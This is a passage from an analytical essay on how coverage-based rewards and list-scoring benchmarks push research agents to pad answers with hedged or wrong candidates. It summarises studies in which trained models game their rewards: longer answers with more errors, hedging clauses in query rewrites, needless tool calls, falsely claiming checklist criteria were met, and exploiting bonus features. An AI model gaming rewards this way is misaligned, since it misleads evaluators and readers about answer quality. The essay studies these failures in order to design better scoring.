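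- The scorer must merge duplicates. Otherwise, "expired certificate" and "certificate past its end date" would each earn the gain for a single cause.
- Omissions must count as zero. If the scorer ignores them, the safest report lists only near-certain causes or none at all.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which combines a reward for correct answers with the Brier rule, notes that scoring every possible answer is generally impractical for language models. It mainly trains models to give one answer with one confidence level. Here the scorer would need only the true causes, which a complete checklist would supply, and a verdict on each cause in the report. It wouldn't need every possible answer, because false causes that the report omits add no penalty.

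Puri and colleagues extend that reward to lists. Their reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty, which they apply only to the listed answers. This works in their setting because the length of the list is fixed, at three for the medical questions. If an agent could choose the length and gave honest probabilities, its expected reward would be 1.92 for listing the top three causes of the outage and 2.87 for listing all ten, so it would again score higher with the longer list.

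## What happens when models are trained on coverage alone

If listing extra candidates raises a coverage reward, a model trained on that reward should write longer answers with more wrong claims. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a close version of this prediction. They trained a small open model against checklists, then used three stronger models to compare its answers from before and after training, once with the checklist and once without it.

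### Training on medical and science checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. It answered from memory without searching, so it wasn't a research agent. But every weight in its training checklists was positive, so its reward was the plain coverage reward. They ran the training four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and training grader (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). The medical runs used 12,519 questions and the science runs used 19,806.

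The three stronger models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They took no part in the training, but every 25 steps they regraded the model's answers to 300 test questions using the same checklists.

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met since the previous check. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of these, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. In science the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With the strong grader it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine under the weak grader, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

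Training with the strong grader also gave better results on HealthBench, whose questions weren't part of the training. The model scored 0.214 before training. With the weak grader, its score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The medical run with the strong grader went well by checklist standards. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its final answers with the base model's on 500 questions. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions without ties, the panel chose the trained model when it had the checklist and the base model when it didn't.

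The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the same two models answered HealthBench questions. (The published changes come from unrounded ratings.)

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
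| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

These judges were instructed to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard, but the 78.4 percent partly reflects that instruction. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their share of all claims. A rating of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a 3 means three or four. An answer that doubles in length with the same share of errors can therefore drop on this scale.

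On HealthBench the preference for the base model was much weaker, at 57 percent of the 718 questions without a tie. The questions themselves probably explain this better than HealthBench's checklists do. Training lengthened the average answer from 2,067 to 3,444 characters on HealthBench, compared with 2,086 to 5,778 on the medical test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its checklists, which give more weight to absence criteria, but that can't explain the ratings, because the judges saw no checklist and the model's training was the same.

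A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, and by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a checklist.

### What the checklists rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues think the checklists are largely responsible, because presence criteria carry 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6 percent. They divided these groups into narrower types of criteria and measured how much of each type the answers satisfied before and after the medical training.

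| Type of criterion | Example | Share of weight | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | states a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Entity enumeration | lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
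| Topic mention | discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Constraint (absence) | doesn't invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Verified correctness (absence) | contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Of the criterion types, entity enumeration is the closest to hedged enumeration. An answer that names ten symptoms, three of them right, could meet a criterion that asks for at least three. After training, the model met more of these criteria, with a rise of 18 points, compared with 12.5 points for specific assertions, which require a precise fact. But the rise doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because a model that learned to name three correct symptoms instead of two would also meet more of these criteria.

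Each type's contribution to the overall gain of 13.5 points is its rise multiplied by its share of the weight. Specific assertions supplied a little under half of the gain, entity enumeration about a quarter, and safety disclaimers just over a fifth. Disclaimers improved the most, probably because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Such cautious advice isn't a hedge in the sense used here, because it doesn't weaken any particular claim.

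### More claims, with the same share of errors

Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the factual claims from the answers and counted how many were incorrect. They had answers to each question from eight points in training, so they could check what changed as an answer met more criteria. They first subtracted each question's own average, which left only the changes on the same question during training. Without this step, meeting more criteria would have seemed to go with accuracy, because answers to hard questions meet fewer criteria and contain more errors.

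| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Entity enumeration met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.525 | +0.323 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.264 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | +0.101 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.042 | −0.122 |

Meeting more presence criteria was associated with making more claims and more incorrect claims, but not with a higher share of incorrect claims. For example, an answer might grow from 20 claims with four wrong to 40 claims with eight wrong. The reader would see twice as many errors, although each claim would be as likely to be correct as before.

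Hedged enumeration should have produced worse figures than these. In the outage example, precision fell as the list grew, because each extra candidate was less likely to be true. If the medical model had mostly been adding hedged guesses, its share of incorrect claims should have risen as it met more criteria. Perhaps most of what it added was true but unnecessary, or the count may have treated hedged guesses as true statements about a possibility. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure hedging, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

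The correlations are fairly weak too. A correlation of 0.204 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the number of incorrect claims. Each of the four configurations had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. Mahmoud and colleagues say they haven't established a cause, and suggest changing the weights or adding targeted negative criteria as the next step. Ryu and colleagues have since tried a related change by adding a reward for precision.

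### Whether shorter answers solve the problem

If the only problem were that answers say too much, shorter answers should fix it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical checklists. It measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and what it calls appropriateness with separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

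Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In another version of the training, halving the maximum length brought the average down to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. This suggests that length wasn't the only cause of the drop in appropriateness, but doesn't prove it, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

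The paper attributes the loss in appropriateness to adding up separate criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. In one variant, the grader kept the same criteria but gave credit for a group of them only if the answer met them all. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

One of the paper's experiments comes close to measuring how much a bare mention adds to the reward. Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

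| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The score change from paraphrasing gives a rough estimate of the noise, and only naming a checklist item changed the score by clearly more than that. A model could delete the most important advice, name one checklist item and still raise its score. The edits named items that were on the checklist, so the 7.3 points are the gain from a correct guess. A wrong guess would usually add nothing, and the edit that recommended a needless test shows that even a potentially harmful addition can go unpenalized.

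In science, the same edit lowered the reward by 0.8 points on average and left it unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The science criteria require things like a derivation, which a brief mention can't provide. So the benefit of listing depends a good deal on how the checklist author words the criteria.

The effect of training also varied by subject. On a common scale, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a checklist didn't always agree. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90 percent of the pairs it decided. A judge's preference seems to depend largely on how far it treats completeness as making up for length. The three judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues were more consistent, each preferring the base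 model on 68 to 73 percent of questions.

### A recall-only reward for tool calls

The chemistry agent that learned to make 18.33 tool calls per question provides much clearer evidence about cause, although tool calls aren't claims. Dariani and colleagues skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples, so the recall-only reward was the agent's only training signal.

Before training, the model chose tools with a precision of 85.09 percent and a recall of 86.17 percent. Training on recall alone raised recall to 98.25 percent and cut precision to 19.70 percent. Dariani and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward based on F1, which combines precision and recall. The resulting model had a precision of 94.33 percent and a recall of 89.98 percent. It made 3.06 tool calls per question, close to the 3.15 it needed, and always finished with an answer.

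Only the reward differed between these two runs, so it is the most likely cause of the very large number of calls. However, recall was about eight points lower with the F1 reward.

Still, a tool call is only analogous to a claim. The agent makes a call to get information, and a wasted call mainly uses up computing time, whereas a wrong claim reaches the reader, who may act on it. A program also checks each call by exact matching, so the agent can't hedge a call or benefit from a lenient grader. And about half of the calls were repeats, so the agent was only partly listing new candidates.

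Extra material can even be useful at the retrieval stage. *T-Search* (2026) describes an agent that finds passages for answering hard questions. In early experiments, rewards based on precision or F1 led it to search less and stop with incomplete evidence, so its developers made recall the main reward. A later stage can ignore a spare passage fairly easily, but the engineer with ten possible causes has no later stage to filter them.

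Critiques resemble the claims in a report because each one asserts that an answer has some fault. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a recall reward led the model to produce excess critiques, which raised its training reward while its benchmark performance got worse.

### Hedging clauses in search queries

The clearest report of a model learning to hedge for reward comes from video search. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at TikTok that rewrites a user's search query based partly on the video they have just watched. Someone who watches a clip about marathons and then searches for "shoes" might get results for "running shoes for a marathon". Nobody knows for certain which rewrite is correct, so the reward is based on what users did. A separate relevance model scores the rewritten query against videos users tended to click and videos they tended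 to ignore. The reward is roughly the first score divided by the second, with a smaller term for randomly chosen videos.

During a pilot, the model began adding hedging clauses to its query rewrites, naming several things the user might have meant. These rewrites did better than ones that made a single guess, because the relevance model gives slightly higher scores to queries that share words with a video. The clicked videos usually covered more intents than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised the scores for clicked videos and hardly changed the scores for ignored ones.

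A second weakness further reduced the penalty for long rewrites. The system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the relevance model scored only the text before the cutoff, so running past the limit carried no penalty.

Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because they were tracking the average length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit. Both were climbing week after week while the measures based on the reward were still improving. They then multiplied the reward by two penalties:

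$$r = r_{\text{base}} \times \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here $L$ is the rewrite's length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 otherwise. The penalties are small. A 30-token rewrite loses about 0.9 percent of its reward, or about 2.9 percent if it hit the limit.

To test them, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data.

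| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites hitting the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The shorter rewrites scored better even on the original measure of relevance, so the hedging had gained the model very little by then. However, the comparison doesn't include a count of hedging clauses, so their decline is inferred from the drop in length. Wen and colleagues also give no example of the wording, so the clauses may not have contained words like "maybe".

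The tradeoff is the same as in hedged enumeration, but here a relevance model scored the output without a checklist, and the output was a short query that no user had to read. A small length penalty also works better on a query of about 25 tokens than it would on a report.

### Search agents that list several answers

The closest direct evidence from a trained search agent is about short answers. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to search for information and answer multi-step questions, and compared three rewards for the answer. The simplest was word recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the agent's answer. With this reward, the agent added a lot of irrelevant information and its answers became much longer. A separate language model judging correctness rated these answers well below those from agents trained with the other rewards.

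Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = \text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{\ell}{8\,\ell^{*}},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the agent's answer and $\ell^{*}$ the length of the correct one. The penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as it needs to be. If the correct answer is a two-word name, the agent can write 16 words for free, which is enough for eight such names. Doubling that to 16 names costs only 0.2.

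The penalty shortened the answers, but Wu and colleagues observed that the agent could still exploit the reward within the limit "by employing enumeration". They had success with a reward from a language model that judged whether the answer agreed with the correct one. It outperformed the other two rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points on the judge's measure. That measure favours it somewhat because both rely on a language model's judgement, but the gaps are large.

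In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the search agent similarly tended to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. The paper calls the initial reward "exact match", but long answers could only have earned a reward if the match accepted the correct answer anywhere in the text, since a strict comparison would have given them zero. The developers switched to an F1 reward.

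Neither paper counts how many candidates the agents listed or mentions hedged wording, and the tasks were factual questions with one short answer each.

Developers do train agents on coverage to write full reports. Shao and colleagues trained one, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains another with a reward that is half checklist coverage and half format, citations and tool use. But no published experiment seems to have counted the hedged candidates in such an agent's reports before and after training. The evidence that research agents learn to list hedged candidates therefore comes mostly from similar cases. Wu and colleagues saw a search agent list answers, but they used no checklist and reported no hedges. Wen and colleagues saw hedging, but in a query rewriter. The medical studies used checklists, but their models didn't search and nobody counted the hedges.

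A model might also learn a different shortcut first. The model in *OPD Before RL* learned to claim that it had met the criteria, which takes less effort than thinking of ten candidates. Late in that training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2 percent of questions. On those questions, a longer list can't earn more coverage, so training no longer rewards adding candidates.

A controlled experiment could settle much of this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) have already developed a suitable method in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They add a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary checklist score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. They record the score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the model starts optimizing for the bonus. The four features they tried were particular words, blessing phrases,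 self-praise and a fixed format.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature the bonus rewarded was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In one run, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus.

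Hedged lists weren't among the features tested. An experiment could test them by having the main grader reject hedged mentions while the second judge gives a bonus for every hedged candidate that matches the checklist. If Wang and colleagues are right about timing, a model should learn to earn this bonus early, because answers that cover more of a checklist probably already contain more candidates.

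## How tests of research agents score lists of answers, causes and vulnerabilities

Some tests ask an agent for a list instead of a report. A grader can check each item against an answer key and easily count the items that aren't in the key. Test designers disagree about how to score those items. Epoch AI describes one test of research agents that uses precision, recall, F1 or a right-or-wrong mark, depending on the task.

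*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, penalizes every wrong item in an agent's list of answers and ranks agents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Introducing EVMbench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a test, developed with the investment firm Paradigm, in which agents look for security flaws. The detection score is the share of known flaws that the agent finds, and additional findings don't change it. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests whether agents can identify what caused a computer system to fail. A list that misses any true cause gets zero, and a complete list gets a score equal to its precision.

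Suppose an outage has three true causes. The three rules would score four possible lists as follows, where precision is the share of listed causes that are in the answer key.

| List | Recall | F1 | Precision, or zero after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true causes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All three true causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three and one wrong | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| All three and seven wrong | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

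The last three lists have the same recall. The other two rules both penalize wrong causes, but they rank a short, accurate list and a long, complete one differently. F1 scores the two-cause list well above the ten-cause list, while the ITBench-AA rule gives the two-cause list zero.

### Complete answers with wrong extras

DeepSearchQA has 900 questions from 17 fields. Some questions have a single answer, and others have a set. One question asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data from 2023. A language model judges whether each item in the agent's answer means the same as an item in the answer key.

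Besides computing F1, Gupta and colleagues sort answers into four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and "correct with extraneous answers". An answer in the last category contains every correct item and at least one wrong one. They call this the hedging failure mode. One of their examples is an agent that gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney".

They treat that answer as a failure, because a question with a single answer is scored 1 or 0 instead of by the usual F1 formula. Under F1, "Canberra or Sydney" would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and a score of 0.67. An agent that was 60 percent sure of Canberra, and thought the only alternative was Sydney, would then do better by naming both, because naming only Canberra would score 0.60 on average. Under the 1-or-0 rule, naming only Canberra still scores 0.60 on average, but naming both scores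 0.

Gupta and colleagues published results for ten agents and models in January 2026. The last column below gives the share of complete answers that included extras.

| Agent or model | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Share of complete answers with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 11% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 21% |
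| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.78% | 1.89% | 13% |

The published column for extras is misleading on its own because it also depends on how often an agent finds all the correct items. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest figure, mainly because it rarely found them all. When it did, it added wrong items about as often as Google's agent. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Google's agent have similar published figures, but about one in five of o3's complete answers included wrong items, compared with about one in seven of Google's.

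Missing items were a bigger problem than extras for both agents. Google's agent gave partially correct answers to about 14 percent of questions and found no correct items on another 10 percent. For o3 Deep Research, these figures were 24 and 20 percent. But a partially correct answer can also contain wrong items, so the hedging category misses some of the answers that look most like hedged lists. If an agent lists 20 guesses and finds four of the five correct items, its answer counts as partially correct, not as hedging.

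The January figures are out of date. Google replaced its agent in April, as *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced, and by July the best F1 score on DeepSearchQA had risen from 81.9 to at least 95.0. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got that score, and its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, also lists 94.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. *FALCA* (2026), an October paper on training search agents, still uses the test. Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 had a DeepSearchQA section, but by September Anthropic listed only two other tests under agentic search for Claude Fable 5.1. With scores this high, the test may have little room left to separate the best models.

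An agent can average an F1 of 95 and still often add wrong items to its answers. Suppose every question has five correct answers and an agent always finds all five. One wrong extra lowers the F1 for that question from 100 to 91, so the agent could add a wrong item to more than half of its answers and still average 95. We would need the four categories again to know how often the newer models do this, but the Kimi K3 card gives only F1.

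### Why an agent includes a wrong item

The category depends only on the submitted list and the answer key, so several different failures end up with the same label.

An agent might hedge deliberately, for example by giving both Canberra and Sydney when it isn't sure which is Australia's capital. It might also list wrong answers because it failed to apply a condition in the question. Gupta and colleagues describe a question about which botanists, among those whose papers are in a particular library, never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the list of botanists but didn't filter it correctly. If its answer included everyone who qualified and some who didn't, it would count as hedging even though the model never weighed up two possibilities.

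An agent can also keep adding items after the list is complete. In another of their examples, an agent asked which US states border Maine answers "New Hampshire and Vermont". Only New Hampshire borders Maine, but the agent may have been entirely confident about Vermont, which is nearby.

Gupta and colleagues score only the final answer, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. It also makes it hard to tell a hedge from an honest mistake. The agent's search history would help, since it might show whether the agent ever checked the botanists' careers. A stated probability would also help, because an agent that gave Vermont a 20 percent chance was hedging, while one that gave it 95 percent was mistaken about the geography.

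Another option is to ask each question twice, first telling the agent that wrong items carry no penalty and then that a single wrong item means a score of zero. Items the agent drops the second time were probably hedges, and any wrong items it keeps are more likely to be honest mistakes.

Whether an agent lists a wrong item as a hedge or because it believes the item is correct matters a good deal to a developer who wants to fix the agent, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct list. A heavier penalty for wrong items gives an agent a reason to stop hedging, but an agent that believes Vermont borders Maine will keep including the wrong state until it gets better at checking.

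### True findings that the answer key lacks

DeepSearchQA can count items that aren't in its answer key as wrong because its questions have definite answers. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the original answer, and the developers then resolved disagreements or removed the question if it was ambiguous. Most questions about the world don't have such a complete answer key.

EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The answer key contains 117 serious flaws from 40 past security audits. In detection mode, an agent examines the code and writes an audit report, and a language model checks which of the known flaws the report identifies. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested the grading with three different models and found it 99.2 percent accurate.

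The difficulty is with findings that don't match any known flaw. Suppose a contract has four known flaws. One report lists four findings, two of which match, and scores 0.50. Another lists 40 findings, three of which match, and scores 0.75. Somebody would have to investigate the second report's other 37 findings, but the score doesn't include the time this takes or how many of the 37 are false alarms.

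OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether additional findings are false positives or real flaws that the human auditors missed. Most of the known flaws come from audit contests, in which independent auditors compete to find problems within a fixed period. A real flaw may be missing from the key because nobody noticed it in time, or because it was too minor for a test that covers only serious flaws.

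Counting every unlisted finding as false would therefore penalize an agent for finding real flaws that the auditors missed. An agent that reported only the four known flaws would have an F1 of 1.00. If it also reported two real flaws that were not on the list, its precision would drop to 4/6 and its F1 to 0.80. Training on that score would teach the agent not to report new flaws.

Counting every unlisted finding as true is no better, because an agent could then add any number of false alarms without penalty. For the report with 40 findings, precision could be anywhere from 0.075, if all 37 unlisted findings are false, to 1.00, if they are all true. An expert could narrow this range by checking a random sample, which takes much less work than checking everything. If the expert checked ten of the 37 and two were real, the best estimate would be about seven real flaws among the 37, and a precision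 of roughly 0.26 for the whole report. A sample of ten gives only a rough figure, but it is enough to show that most of the findings are false.

The same problem affects literature search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) compares search results with the reference lists of published papers, though it cautions in its title that these lists "Are Not a Ground Truth". The highest precision any system achieved in its first 20 results was 14.7 percent, or about three papers. This score doesn't distinguish irrelevant papers among the other 17 from any useful ones that the human authors didn't know about or had no reason to cite.

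A checklist for a research report is more like EVMbench than DeepSearchQA in this respect, because nobody can list every true and useful thing that a report on an outage might contain.

Recall-only scoring doesn't always lead to long lists. OpenAI observed that agents in detection mode sometimes stopped after finding a single flaw instead of examining the rest of the code, even though finding more could have raised their scores. An agent has no particular reason to respond to a score it has neither trained on nor been told about. The medical models and the chemistry agent discussed earlier had trained on their scores.

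The best agent in the original EVMbench results found 45.6 percent of the known flaws. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test in early 2026 with 26 combinations of models and supporting software, the best found 47.5 percent. They note that such tests don't penalize false positives, so these scores probably overstate how useful the agents are in practice. They say the same of their own additional test, which contains 22 security incidents with exactly one known flaw each. A report on one of these incidents would get full marks if it listed the known flaw along with thirty false positives.

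### Giving zero for a missed cause

ITBench-AA is the closest of these tests to the engineer's problem. Each of its 59 tasks contains a record of a system failure, including logs, alerts and a map of how the parts connect. The systems run on Kubernetes, software for managing many programs across a group of machines. The agent has to submit the smallest set of independent components that caused the failure, in a fixed data format, so it can't hedge a guess with "possibly". Each agent attempts every task three times, and its overall score is the average.

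The word "smallest" in the task makes precision here stricter than a count of true statements. Some of the failures are deliberate, produced by tools that engineers use to test how a system copes with faults. If an agent names the right component and also the tool that introduced the fault, the tool counts as a false positive. So does a symptom that appeared alongside the real fault. Both are real, and the tool arguably did cause the failure, but an engineer deciding what to repair doesn't need them in the list.

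Artificial Analysis and IBM observed that models which investigate too much tend to submit fault-injection tools and symptoms as causes. The results at the launch in May 2026 fit this observation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent. However, the models could differ in many other ways, so the number of turns may not explain the difference in scores.

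Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47 percent. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. A score of 56 percent is hard to interpret by itself. The model might have submitted a perfect list in 56 percent of its attempts and missed a cause in the rest. Or it might have found every cause every time, with wrong components making up 44 percent of each list. In the first case the model needs to search more thoroughly, and in the second it needs to be more selective.

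### When an extra cause still pays

The ITBench-AA rule clearly discourages very long lists, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. Suppose an agent lists $k$ causes for an outage that has $m$ true ones, and let $c$ be the probability that the list contains all of them. The expected score is

$$c \times \frac{m}{k}$$

Adding another cause increases $k$ by one, which lowers the score of a complete list, but it may also increase $c$. If the new probability is $c'$, the addition pays when

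$$\frac{c'}{c} > 1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

If there is only one true cause, adding a less likely candidate to the list always lowers the expected score, because that score is the average probability of the listed candidates. Suppose the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Naming only the most likely one gives an expected score of 0.50, naming the top two gives 0.8/2 = 0.40, and naming all three gives 1/3, or about 0.33.

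The result can be different when there are two true causes. Suppose the agent is certain that an expired certificate was one cause, and that the other was either a lack of database connections or a full disk, with equal probability.

- Listing the certificate and one of the other two has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, because the list is complete half the time.
- Listing all three has an expected score of 1 × 2/3 = 0.67, because the list is always complete and always contains one wrong cause.

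The agent should list all three. It would need to be more than two-thirds sure of one candidate before leaving the other out.

The engineer might want that, but the list doesn't show that the certificate is certain and the other two are alternatives. In an ordinary report, the writer could explain this in a sentence.

The incentive grows with the number of true causes, because each wrong cause then makes up a smaller part of the list. Suppose there are ten causes, and the agent is certain of nine and 90 percent sure which of two candidates is the tenth. Its expected score is 0.90 if it leaves out the less likely candidate and 10/11, or about 0.91, if it lists both.

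Uncertainty about the number of causes has a similar effect. Suppose the certificate was certainly a cause, and there is a 40 percent chance that the database connections were a second one. Listing only the certificate scores 1 if it was the only cause and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.60. Listing both scores 1 if both were causes and 0.5 if only the certificate was, which averages 0.70. So the agent scores higher on average by including a cause it thinks is probably wrong, as long as the chance that it is right is above one in three.

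The rule does at least limit how many candidates are worth listing. In the earlier outage with ten candidates and three true causes, the best list under the coverage reward was all ten. Under this rule, that list always scores 0.30. The probabilities of the five least likely candidates sum to 0.40, so there is at least a 60 percent chance that the top five include all three true causes. Listing only the top five therefore has an expected score of at least 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.36.

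A stricter rule, such as DeepSearchQA's fully correct rate, would remove the incentive entirely. It gives credit only when the list matches the key exactly, so the best strategy is always to submit the set most likely to be exactly right. In the example with the 40 percent chance, listing only the certificate would score 0.60 on average, and listing both would score 0.40. The drawback is that a list with one wrong cause scores zero, the same as an empty list.

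In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, graders mark documents against a checklist, but a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule would deter listing many hedged guesses only if the graders also treat a wrong guess worded with "may" as a hallucination.

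## Scoring the factual precision of each claim

A grader can mark a list of causes against an answer key, but a research report makes many claims that no key contains. A claim checker can still look for evidence for each one. Factual precision is the share of a report's checkable claims that the evidence supports. It penalizes false claims stated outright, but penalizes hedged ones much less.

### From a paragraph to a score

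Suppose the shop's payment service goes down again on 4 March, this time only because it ran out of database connections. An agent's report on the outage includes this paragraph:

> The shop has taken card payments since 2015 and rents its servers in Dublin. Expired certificates can cause outages like this, and so can full disks. Payment services sometimes run out of database connections. A faulty update may have been responsible, or attackers may have been. An outage like this is every engineer's nightmare.

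A claim checker typically works in six steps:

1. Split the text into short claims. The first sentence contains two, one about card payments and one about servers.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "Attackers may have been" becomes "Attackers may have taken down the shop's payment service on 4 March".
3. Drop anything that evidence can't settle, such as the remark about nightmares.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim. The checker may use a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, the open web or the report's own sources.
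5. Label each claim as supported or not supported.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

If the checker can search both the web and the shop's records, the result might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has taken card payments since 2015 | the shop's website | supported |
| The shop rents its servers in Dublin | the shop's records | supported |
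| Expired certificates can take down payment services | reports on other outages | supported |
| Full disks can take down payment services | reports on other outages | supported |
| Payment services sometimes run out of database connections | technical guides | supported |
| A faulty update may have taken down the service on 4 March | a log of an update on 3 March | supported |
| Attackers may have taken down the service on 4 March | none | not supported |

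The paragraph scores 6/7, or 0.86, although the engineer can't learn from it what went wrong. If the checker read each of the five hedged causes as a statement about what happened on 4 March, only the one about database connections would pass, and the score would be 3/7, or 0.43.

### From biographies to web searches

The method began with biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write about 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. They scored individual facts because about 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. For a response $y$ with a set of facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

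$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3 percent. Two people labelling the same facts agreed on 88 to 96 percent of them, depending on which model wrote the text.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia, but much less so for an outage report. With equal weights, the location of the servers counts as much as the cause of the failure. Marinescu and colleagues avoid the assumption about contradictions by calculating probabilities. In their method, a claim with no evidence either way keeps a probability of 0.5 and doesn't count as supported.

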